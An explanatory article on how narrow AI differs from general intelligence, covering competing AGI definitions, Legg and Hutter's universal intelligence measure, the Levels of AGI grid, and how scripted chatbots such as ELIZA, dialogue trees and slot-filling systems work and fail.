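# Narrow and general AI: how a scripted chatbot differs from a general reasoner, and how researchers test for generality

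## What narrow and general mean, and how AGI has been defined

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call a system narrow if it is competent at only one task or a small, fixed set of tasks, however well it does them. Generality is the breadth of tasks that a system can do or learn to do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability, though people who use the term disagree about how broad, how good and how quick to learn such a system must be. A scripted chatbot and a general reasoner can produce similar small talk, but the chatbot replies from rules or texts that its developers wrote in advance, while the general reasoner can handle problems that nobody prepared it for.

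A system's breadth, the range of tasks it can attempt, is separate from its level of performance on them. A pocket calculator is narrow but superhuman. It multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more accurately than any person, but can do nothing outside arithmetic. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was a broad system. It is a language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and that people can then direct to many tasks with a prompt, the text or other input to which the model responds. With a suitable prompt, GPT-2 would attempt a translation, a summary, a quiz answer or a short story, but the results were mostly poor.

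Researchers compare systems using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. To interpret a score in human terms, they also need a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. A calculator would beat any human baseline on an arithmetic benchmark, but that result would not show how broad its abilities are.

### From Descartes to the term "AGI"

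René Descartes drew much the same line in 1637. In the *Discourse on the Method*, he gave two signs that would distinguish a human-shaped machine from a person. First, the machine might utter words, even in response to a touch on a particular spot, but it could not arrange them to answer the meaning of whatever people said to it. Second, it might do some things better than any person but would fail at others, because each of its actions needs its own special arrangement of parts. He called reason a universal instrument, one that works in every kind of situation, and thought it impossible in practice for a single machine to hold enough separate arrangements for all the occasions of life.

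The pioneers of AI in the 1950s wanted to build systems with broad abilities, but by the late 1990s the field's best-known successes were single-task systems such as Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the spread of the term AGI as an attempt by frustrated researchers to return to the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, says in the same article that she heard the term as a put-down of everyone with more limited goals, and she points out that some of those limited projects later moved the field forward.

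The phrase is a little older than that movement. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about future weapons and the danger of an arms race. He meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and could take over almost any part of an industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind.

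Few people in AI noticed. A few years later, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel considered too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel dates the suggestion to "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, gives 2001. Goertzel had decided against "strong AI" because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insult to systems like Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds.

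The book, published in 2007, defines AGI as systems that have some self-understanding and autonomy, can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems they "didn't know about at the time of their creation". This definition drops Gubrud's comparison with the brain and adds learning. Most later definitions keep only part of it.

### The main kinds of definition

Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. There are fewer definitions of AGI, and most fall into five groups.

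The most familiar definitions describe AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Legg and Goertzel spread this version. A system that reads, plans, calculates, argues and writes about as well as ordinary people would qualify even if it had no body. The restriction to cognitive tasks is partly historical. According to Mitchell, definitions stopped including physical tasks once it became clear that robots would go on struggling to handle objects. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier formulations in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* and found that this one doesn't specify which tasks or which people. The psychologist Gary Marcus doesn't accept the restriction to cognitive tasks, and one of his five proposed tests is to cook competently in an arbitrary kitchen. He also asks for reliability as well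 as flexibility.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This bar is higher, since the system must beat people at most paid work and do so largely on its own. Some similar definitions are easier to meet. Forecasters often ask experts about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. An advantage of using economic value is that people already measure it. But Morris and colleagues object that some abilities associated with intelligence have no clear price, and that law or custom might keep a system out of a job it could do. The wording also matters commercially. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI described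 the money as support for building AGI, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as varied and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), they base this definition on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results. This lets a tester check the abilities one at a time. A system that proved hard theorems but could not remember yesterday's conversation would fail on memory. A system could pass without any professional-grade skill.

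Another family of definitions is based on learning, and present skill matters much less. The roboticist Murray Shanahan describes AGI as AI that is not specialised but "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". François Chollet, who created a well-known test with unfamiliar puzzles, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The answer depends on whether intelligence means learning ability or present skill, because the child learns fast but can do little. A program that only retrieves prepared answers does not meet a learning definition, however many answers it holds.

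Legg and Hutter's own definition belongs to the last family, which measures how well an agent achieves goals across many environments. The next part explains its formula.

The families can disagree about the same system. Suppose an AI does every desk job better than the specialists do, but needs months of retraining before it can take on a new kind of work. It meets, or nearly meets, the definition by human cognitive tasks. It meets OpenAI's if desk jobs make up most of the valuable work. Hendrycks and colleagues' verdict would depend on how they scored its ability to store new knowledge. Under a learning definition it fails. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes this situation, in which one system gets both "yes" and "no", and gives GPT-4 as a real case. In 2023 a Microsoft team reported "sparks" of AGI in that language model. Both sides of the debate largely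 agreed about what GPT-4 did, but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. The same difficulty affects announcements that AGI has arrived, such as the one by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang that Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts the definitions into slightly different groups and finds none of them satisfactory alone. According to the paper, definitions by breadth ignore the resources needed to achieve the performance, definitions by transfer to new tasks rely on learning but leave out how it works, and lists of capabilities are never complete. The paper calls for a definition that combines the groups, which it says the field has not produced.

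### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter began by describing intelligence informally, as how well an agent can achieve its goals across many different environments, and then expressed each part of this description mathematically. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number for how well the agent is doing, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The coins are the environment, the guess is the action and the money is the reward. The best policy with fair coins is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess.

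The measure is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

and its symbols mean the following.

- $\pi$ (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each action.
- $\mu$ (mu) is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
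- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. It lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is the sum, the agent's "universal intelligence".

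Legg and Hutter give two reasons for weighting simple environments more heavily than complex ones. First, infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight. Their main reason is Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Their example is an intelligence-test question that asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. People answer 10, but the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6, 8, followed by 58. The test treats 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler. An agent that expects simple explanations should do well on average, and the weights ensure that it does.

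A small example shows how the sum favours breadth. Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of $2^{-3} = 0.125$ and $2^{-5} = 0.03125$. A specialist that scores 0 in the simpler environment and a perfect 1 in the more complex one gets a total of 0.031. A generalist that scores 0.6 in both gets $0.6 \times 0.15625$, or about 0.094. The generalist's total is three times higher, even though it scores lower than the specialist in the more complex environment.

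The result depends on which environment the specialist does well in. If it scored 1 in the simpler environment and 0 in the other, it would get 0.125 and beat the generalist. Changing the reference computer can also reverse the result. Legg and Hutter note that this changes any $K$ by no more than a constant, which they expect to be small. But $K$ is in the exponent of the weight, so lowering it by two bits quadruples the weight. If another reference computer needed 5 bits for the first environment and 3 for the second, the original specialist would beat the generalist. The ranking is therefore more reliable when agents' scores are far apart than when they are close.

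Legg and Hutter apply their measure of intelligence to Deep Blue. Its expected reward at chess is very high, but chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue earns almost no reward in the others. They compare it with a very simple learning program, which starts with an empty table and records the observations it meets, the actions it tries and the rewards that follow. Nine times in ten the program takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it picks at random. It would lose every game of chess but still scores higher than Deep Blue, because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

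Nobody can compute the measure exactly. To establish $K$ for an environment, one must find the shortest program that describes it, which means ruling out every shorter program. Some of those will run for a long time without producing anything, and no general method can tell whether such a program will ever stop. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. One can therefore find short descriptions but cannot, in general, be sure that no shorter one exists. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, is uncomputable for the same reason. Legg and Hutter call uncomputability the main drawback of their definition. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as unsuitable for testing real agents directly and proposes a workable substitute.

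The formula still helps show what any test of generality involves. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that it also works as an intelligence measure when $E$ is a smaller set. Anyone who builds a benchmark chooses such a set of tasks and decides how much each one counts, usually without the notation.

### The Levels of AGI grid

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a more practical approach, using a grid that separates a system's breadth from its level of performance. The narrow column covers a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. The general column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning new skills. The rows compare a system's performance with that of people. The examples below are selected from theirs.

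| Level | Standard | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa; the best language models on some tasks | no system yet |
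| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | no system yet |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | no system yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | no system yet |

Systems are compared only with adults who have the relevant skill, so the standard for English essays comes from people who are literate and fluent in English. To be placed at a level in the general column, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, and it may do better on some. Morris and colleagues placed the systems in September 2023, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger than the four in the general column.

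Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its contemporaries at Level 1 in the general column, "Emerging AGI", but later papers have misreported this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* attributes to them the view that current systems are "Competent" narrow AI and have reached no level of AGI. The confusion probably arises because language models appear in both columns. Morris and colleagues listed them under Competent Narrow AI only for a few tasks, such as short essays and simple coding. They judged the models to be emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and questions of fact, which determined their overall placement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, report the placement correctly.

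The grid places Siri in a higher row than ChatGPT but a narrower column, the same contrast as between a calculator and an early language model. (The calculator is at Level 0, since Morris and colleagues do not count it as AI.) Rival definitions also fit into the grid, and much of the disagreement over the term AGI is about which row it should apply to. Morris and colleagues match the definition based on typical human cognitive tasks with Competent AGI and OpenAI's definition with Exceptional AGI. They match Emerging AGI with the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI because of their breadth.

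Several choices in the grid are open to dispute. Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do and ignore how it does it, so they require neither consciousness nor human-like thinking. They require the potential to do a task, even if nobody has deployed the system to do it. They leave out physical tasks, though they accept that physical skills would add to a system's generality. The biggest gap is that the grid is not yet a test, because, as Scientific American points out, the paper does not specify which tasks to use, how many a system must do to count as general, or how to measure the human standard. The grid also has only two columns for breadth, although Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which varies by degree.

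### Are humans general?

Almost all of these definitions use humans as the example of generality, which some researchers think is a mistake. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that people define generality by what humans can do and then praise humans for being general. They say evolution fitted us for a limited range of tasks, and we do not notice the others. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. He plays far worse than a chess program that is not particularly difficult to write, so they consider him good only by human standards, and humans are bad at chess. They want the field to replace AGI as its goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we do and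 can also do tasks that we cannot.

The Carlsen example shows only that humans reach a modest level at chess. The same brain can also learn law, plumbing and Portuguese, and that range is what people usually mean by breadth. Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument, based on the number of possible tasks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had replied that brains are general in the sense that a computer is, because with enough time, memory and data, a brain could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That seems right, but it holds for any physical system, including any that met their own proposed goal, so it is not a reason to think humans are less general than something else.

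Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, uses formal arguments to reach a related conclusion, that a claim of AGI has no definite meaning until someone states the family of tasks, how often each kind comes up, the measure of success and the resources allowed. Majumdar objects to three popular definitions. "Human-level" has no fixed meaning, because people differ enormously and no standard list of tasks exists. "Can solve any problem" is impossible, since some problems are undecidable, and if one restricts the problems, the definition depends entirely on the restriction. "Can learn anything" conflicts with the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems. (Legg and Hutter avoid this last result by giving more weight to simple environments, in which some agents do beat others.)

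He also proves that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make a system stop counting as an AGI. This matters less if the definition uses a plain pass rate. One of his measures of the distance between two mixes is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of tasks. If that distance is 0.01, a system's pass rate can differ between the mixes by at most one percentage point, so a system that barely clears the bar could stop qualifying, but one with a comfortable margin would not. The result is a stronger objection to definitions that require success on every kind of task.

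Goertzel had long since conceded that no real-world intelligence would ever be totally general, though he wrote that some could still be more general than others. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further, arguing in Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist because abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly, and for the same reason they plan poorly for the long term. Even so, one can count how many kinds of task a child, an adult or a program can manage, and the counts will differ.

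Burnell and colleagues defend the human reference point on practical grounds. A system with all human cognitive capabilities would have many applications, so it is worth knowing how far off one is. They propose giving the same tasks, instructions and tools to the system and to a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, then working out what share of those adults the system outperforms. This meets most of Majumdar's conditions. A claim that a system beats 60% of such adults on a published set of tasks, with a web browser and an hour for each task, is either true or false. It is a claim about breadth only if the tasks are varied, and choosing them remains a human judgement.

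## How scripted chatbots work and where they fail

Scripted chatbots began with ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1960s. It replied to messages that people typed in ordinary English. Weizenbaum (1966) explained the program in enough detail for others to rebuild it, partly so that it would impress them less. He wrote that the "magic crumbles away" once people understand how such a program works.

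ELIZA consists of a program, which finds words and rearranges them, and a script, which is a separate file of keywords, patterns and replies. Changing the script changes the kind of conversation, and Weizenbaum had scripts in Welsh and German as well as English. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitates a Rogerian psychotherapist, who draws patients out mostly by turning their own statements back to them.

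### ELIZA step by step

When the user finishes typing, ELIZA goes through these steps.

1. It reads the text from left to right and looks up each word in the script's list of keywords. The longest list Weizenbaum had tried held about 50.
2. As it reads, it swaps "I" with "you", "my" with "your", and so on.
3. It keeps a single phrase. At a comma or full stop, it discards everything that follows if it has already found a keyword. Otherwise it discards everything before that point and reads on.
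4. It picks the keyword with the highest rank, a number that the script's author chose. In a tie, the first one in the sentence wins.
5. It tries the patterns under that keyword, in order, until one fits. The pattern splits the sentence into numbered parts.
6. It takes a reply template that belongs to the pattern and copies the numbered parts into the gaps.

Weizenbaum's own example is "You are very helpful." The keyword is "you". ELIZA replaces it with "I", which gives the ungrammatical "I are very helpful", and then tries the patterns listed under "you" in order. The first is `0 I REMIND YOU OF 0`, where each 0 stands for any number of words, including none. It doesn't fit. The second, `0 I ARE 0`, fits and splits the sentence into four parts: nothing, "I", "are" and "very helpful". The first template for this pattern is `WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM 4`. ELIZA replaces the 4 with the fourth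 part and prints WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM VERY HELPFUL. The next time the pattern fits, ELIZA uses the next template, which begins DOES IT PLEASE YOU TO BELIEVE. After the fourth template, it returns to the first.

The ranks decide which part of a sentence gets a response. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "I" would lead to a dull reply such as "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum reasoned that people who talk about "everybody" usually have someone particular in mind, so he gave "everybody" a rank of 2 and left "I" at 0. One of the replies for "everybody" is a question about who the user is thinking of. The highest rank in DOCTOR, 50, belongs to "computer" and a few related words. If a user types "My brother sold my computer to pay for drugs", ELIZA's first reply is DO COMPUTERS WORRY YOU.

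ELIZA copies words without using their meaning. One DOCTOR pattern looks for "your" (after the swap) followed by a family word such as "mother". In the conversation that Weizenbaum published, the patient types that her mother takes care of her, and ELIZA replies with a good question, WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY TAKES CARE OF YOU. But if a patient who has already mentioned a relative once types "My father died yesterday", the same template produces WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY DIED YESTERDAY.

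If a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA prints either a stock line such as PLEASE GO ON or a reworded copy of an earlier remark. It stores such a copy whenever "my" is the top keyword in a sentence, and it prints the oldest one first. This produced the most impressive reply in Weizenbaum's published conversation. The patient types only "Bullies", and ELIZA prints a question that begins DOES THAT HAVE ANYTHING TO DO WITH and ends with her much earlier remark that her boyfriend had made her come. The program had only retrieved the oldest stored remark, although the reply reads as if a therapist had connected two facts.

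According to ELIZAGEN, a website about the program's history, the philosopher Peter Millican noticed that this reply comes from the last of the four memory templates in the script, and suspected that Weizenbaum had arranged the conversation to look better. Anthony Hay, who wrote a close modern copy of ELIZA, answered that according to the 1966 paper the program picks among these templates at random, which seems enough to clear Weizenbaum.

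### Running the original program again

For about 50 years, nobody seems to have looked at ELIZA's original code. The versions people knew were copies, mainly one in the programming language Lisp that spread through universities and one in BASIC that a magazine printed for hobbyists in 1977. In 2021 Jeff Shrager, who had written the BASIC version, and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of the original among Weizenbaum's papers. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team got it working. They typed in most of the roughly 2,600 lines by hand, wrote replacements for a few missing functions, and ran the result on software that imitates the original IBM computer, where ELIZA held a conversation again on December 21, 2024.

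The restored program reproduced the 1966 conversation except in two places. The printout was of an earlier version than the published one and lacked some functions that the paper describes. As a result, the program answered one sentence with the raw instruction "= DIT", and the team had to change "I'm" to "I am" in another to avoid gibberish.

Running the code also exposed a bug that the team thinks they would probably not have found by reading it. A sentence containing a number, such as "you are 999 today", crashes the program because ELIZA treats the number as a memory address and tries to read from it.

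The discovery most relevant to generality is ELIZA's teaching mode, which Weizenbaum had mentioned only in passing. If the user types a plus sign, ELIZA prints PLEASE INSTRUCT ME and accepts new rules. Lane and colleagues added a rule for the word "hi" that replies HELLO FROM and then copies the rest of the sentence. They typed "hi there you fun program you", and ELIZA printed HELLO FROM THERE I FUN PROGRAM I. Then they typed "hi to all my friends" and got YOUR FRIENDS, because "my" outranked "hi". They fixed this by raising the rank of "hi" to 9. The old rules also mishandled some sentences, turning "Your spoon is too big" into WHAT ABOUT YOUR OWN SPOON IS TOO BIG. ELIZA only stores the rules it receives, so the teacher has to notice when a new rule clashes with the others.

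### Dialogue trees and their size

ELIZA accepts any typed sentence, so it may reply badly. Many later chatbots avoid this risk by offering the user a list of choices. Their script is a dialogue tree, in which each choice leads to a prepared reply and the next set of choices. The program only has to keep track of the user's place in the tree.

Nothing in such a conversation goes wrong if the author has written every box. The trouble is how many there are. With five choices at every turn, there are 5 possible conversations after one turn, 25 after two, and after ten turns

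$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625.$$

These are only the endings. The author also needs an opening and a reply at every point along the way, which makes

$$1 + 5 + 5^2 + \dots + 5^{10} = 12{,}207{,}031$$

texts. At a minute each, with a working year of 2,000 hours, writing them would take one person about a century. An eleventh turn would multiply the number of endings by five again. And five choices a turn is very few compared with what people can type, so a tree with an answer ready for every possible conversation exists only as a thought experiment.

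Working chatbots are much smaller, because their authors use a few devices to keep the tree from growing.

One way to limit this growth is to merge branches. In the extreme case, all five replies at each turn lead to the same next question, so the author writes only ten questions and fifty replies, 60 texts instead of 12 million. But the user's first choice then affects only the first reply, and a user who notices this will feel ignored. Storing facts about the conversation can partly fix this. PARRY, a chatbot that the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby built in the early 1970s to imitate a paranoid patient, kept running scores for anger and fear. A high anger score made it choose from a set of hostile replies (Jurafsky and Martin, 2021, *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems*). But stored facts bring back some of the growth. Ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways, and the author must decide which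 replies depend on which facts, with no guarantee that every combination will make sense.

With a menu, a chatbot doesn't have to interpret language. If a bank's chatbot offers only "check my balance" and "make a payment", it can't misinterpret the user's choice. Menus work poorly for users whose problem isn't on the list, or who don't know what the bank calls it.

The third device is to return to a main menu. Suppose the menu has five topics, each with two further levels of five choices, and then sends the user back to the start. The designer has to write 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 texts, and the conversation can last as long as the user likes. But each return to the menu erases the context, and someone whose problem isn't on any branch can loop through the menus indefinitely.

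### Intents, slots and policies

Dialogue trees are impractical for booking flights. With 100 cities and a year of dates, a tree would need a branch for each of the 100 × 99 × 365, or about 3.6 million, combinations of origin, destination and day. In 1977, Daniel Bobrow and colleagues published a solution in GUS, a program for planning trips. According to *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), GUS's frame-based design dominated commercial dialogue systems for more than 30 years and was widely used from about 2010 in phone assistants such as Apple's Siri.

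The design replaces the tree with a form, which its inventors called a frame. Each blank, or slot, in the form accepts one type of value, such as a city or a date. The system first identifies the user's intent (the general task the user wants done, such as showing flights or setting an alarm) and chooses the form for that task. It then takes slot values from the user's words and follows a policy to choose its next step. The simplest policy is to ask questions until the slots are full, then search a database and report the result in a prepared sentence.

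Suppose someone types "I want to fly to San Francisco on Monday afternoon please." The system identifies the intent as a search for flights, puts "San Francisco" in the destination slot, converts it to the airport code SFO, and records Monday afternoon as the departure time. The origin slot is still empty, so the policy selects its question, "From what city are you leaving?" The user types "Boston", and the system searches for flights and copies the results into a template. One form and a few questions cover all 3.6 million trips, and the user can give the facts in any order or all at once.

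Many of these systems use machine learning to interpret what the user says. People label thousands of example sentences with the right intents and slots, and the system learns to label new ones. A simple system might instead use a handwritten rule, such as treating "wake me up" and "set an alarm" as the same intent. The learned version handles many more wordings, but it is still a scripted chatbot because it can choose only from the intents its developers listed, and in the simpler learned systems the replies are still templates.

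The policy can also allow for mistakes. Jurafsky and Martin describe a system that compares its confidence in what it heard with three thresholds. Below the first, it rejects what it heard with a line such as "I'm sorry, I didn't understand that." Between the first and second, it asks the user to confirm. Between the second and third, it includes the confirmation in its next question ("When do you want to travel to Shanghai?"). Above the third, it continues without confirming. Asking for confirmation every time would catch more errors, but it is slow and awkward.

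A scripted chatbot can't answer a request that its script doesn't cover. Suppose a user of the flight system asks, "Can my cello travel in the cabin?" and no intent covers the question. If the system's confidence is low, it prints its standard apology. If its confidence is wrongly high, it may classify the question as a request for a flight because it mentions a cabin, and ask which city the user is leaving from. Rephrasing the question won't help, because nobody wrote an answer to it.

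The other kind is harder to spot, since the user is still talking about the right subject. In a real phone call reproduced by Jurafsky and Martin, a travel agent asks a client what day in May they want to travel. The client answers that they need to be there for a meeting from the 12th to the 15th. The agent has to work out that the meeting is the reason for the trip and that people usually arrive the day before. The client later chooses an evening flight on the 11th. A slot-filling system would look for a date and find two. It might enter the 12th as the departure date, and the client could miss the start of the meeting. The chatbot's author could add a rule that subtracts a day for meetings, but the rule wouldn't cover weddings, and it would be wrong for an afternoon meeting an hour's flight away.

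### Evidence from use

People often credit these programs with far more understanding than they have, a tendency now called the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. In a story that Jurafsky and Martin retell, one of his staff used to ask him to leave the room while she talked to it. When he suggested storing the conversations for later study, people objected that this would invade their privacy, even though they knew ELIZA was software.

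Weizenbaum's explanation was that users supply most of the meaning themselves. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and a psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum chose the role of a therapist because it is one of the few in which a speaker can seem to know almost nothing about the world. The same program in the role of a travel agent would not have fooled anyone for long, because clients would have expected it to book a ticket.

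According to *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), all ten of the largest US commercial banks used chatbots, and more than 98 million people dealt with a bank's chatbot in 2022. (The CFPB puts this at 37% of the population, but it is closer to 30%; 37% would be about right for adults.) Much of the industry used simple rule-based systems, with either a decision tree or a list of keywords that trigger preset replies. Banks used chatbots partly to save money, and one estimate put the saving at about $0.70 per conversation compared with a human agent.

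The CFPB found that these chatbots could handle basic requests but did worse as problems became more complicated. Some recognised that a customer was disputing a charge only if the customer used particular words. Others used menus and returned people to the start, trapping them in what the CFPB calls "doom loops". One person had received a demand for a debt they said they didn't owe, and the company's chat kept telling them to log in, though they had no account. Another went in circles while trying to pay a credit card bill on the day it was due, and expected a late fee.

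Complaints show how a system fails but not how often, since satisfied customers have no reason to write to a regulator. The CFPB also cites a survey in which 80% of people who had used a chatbot felt more frustrated afterwards and 78% needed a human after the chatbot failed to help them. Even if those figures are too high, they suggest that failure was common. The review covers banks in 2023, when some were already moving to language models.

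A better comparison comes from *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025), which reports a randomised trial of two versions of Woebot, a mental-health chatbot that leads users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. The trial assigned 79 adults to the usual rules-based version and 81 to one that used OpenAI language models from before ChatGPT. It lasted two weeks, and neither the participants nor the statistician were told who had which version. Woebot asked about a user's problem, restated it and checked whether it had understood correctly.

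Users judged that the generative version restated the problem correctly 286 times out of 292 (98%), compared with 178 out of 258 (69%) for the rules-based version. The two were close on most other measures. Average satisfaction scores were 24 for the rules-based version and 23.5 for the generative one, and both groups ended with an average score of 3.9 for their bond with the chatbot. People in the rules-based group exchanged more messages, an average of 342 compared with 267.

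Campellone and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to support firm conclusions about differences between groups. They worked for Woebot Health, which funded the trial. But a gap of 29 percentage points over 550 problem statements is hard to attribute to chance, even though some people contributed several statements. The similar satisfaction scores are weaker evidence, because a small trial can easily miss a modest difference.

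In the generative group, 66% of participants correctly guessed which version they had, compared with 34% in the rules-based group. If everyone chose one of the two answers, about two-thirds of each group thought they had the generative version, so the guesses did not distinguish the versions. Woebot Health noted the same pattern and offered as one explanation that people may be unable to tell the two apart. Yet the rules-based version misread nearly a third of its users' problems, while the generative version hardly ever did. A user's impression of a short, friendly conversation is therefore a poor guide to what the system can do.

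### What scripts do well and what they lack

The main advantage of a script is that its writers know in advance what it can print. A lawyer can approve every sentence, and a clinician can make sure that none of them is a diagnosis. The generative Woebot needed many more safeguards. Its developers gave the model a list of rules, filtered its inputs and outputs, and reviewed all 2,207 replies after the trial. They found no breaches of the rules, but four replies were still unwanted. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had typed something in Spanish. The fourth went to a user who had said only that they were hungover, and it suggested that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories".

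Scripts also need little computing power. ELIZA ran on a computer that about 30 people could share, with 32,000 words of memory for their programs. A script won't produce made-up account balances or interest rates, though it can repeat an outdated figure if nobody updates the text. For a short list of predictable requests, such as paying a bill, these advantages may easily outweigh a language model's flexibility.

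A scripted chatbot lacks four abilities that a general reasoner needs.

- **Handling unforeseen input.** The chatbot can apologise, change the subject or return to the menu, but it can't work out an answer that its authors didn't provide for. Better recognition helps only when the user has found a new way to ask for something that is already on the list.
- **Combining facts.** Weizenbaum gave the example of a user who says he isn't married and later mentions his wife. A listener would guess that he is divorced or widowed, or else confused. ELIZA discards almost everything it reads, so it has nothing to compare. A slot-filling system does keep its facts, but it combines them only in ways that its authors planned, such as checking that the return date comes after the departure.
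- **Learning.** A thousand conversations leave ELIZA's script exactly as it was. Somebody has to read them, see what went wrong and write a new rule. The learned parts of a slot-filling system improve when people label more examples, but the system doesn't acquire a new intent by talking to customers.
- **Use outside the scripted subject.** A flight system can't book a hotel until someone writes a hotel form, with its own slots, questions and replies. The author can reuse the list of cities, but little else carries over, and the tenth subject takes nearly as much work as the first.

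Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen (2024) note in *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* that the ELIZA framework is Turing complete, which means that with a suitable script and unlimited memory it could carry out any computation that a computer can. Weizenbaum's claim that the limits on ELIZA's understanding lay in the program and not in any script is therefore wrong if taken literally, but it was close to right in practice. To make ELIZA do long division, someone would have to write the method into a script, in effect programming a calculator in an extremely awkward language. The chatbot could then divide, but someone would still have to write in every other ability.

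## The argument from theory: could a large enough dialogue tree be intelligent?

A scripted chatbot fails mostly because nobody wrote the reply it needed. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine without such gaps, which stores a sensible reply to anything a person could type in an hour-long conversation. Block argued that it would talk as well as an intelligent person but have no intelligence. If he is right, conversation alone can't settle whether a system is a general reasoner.

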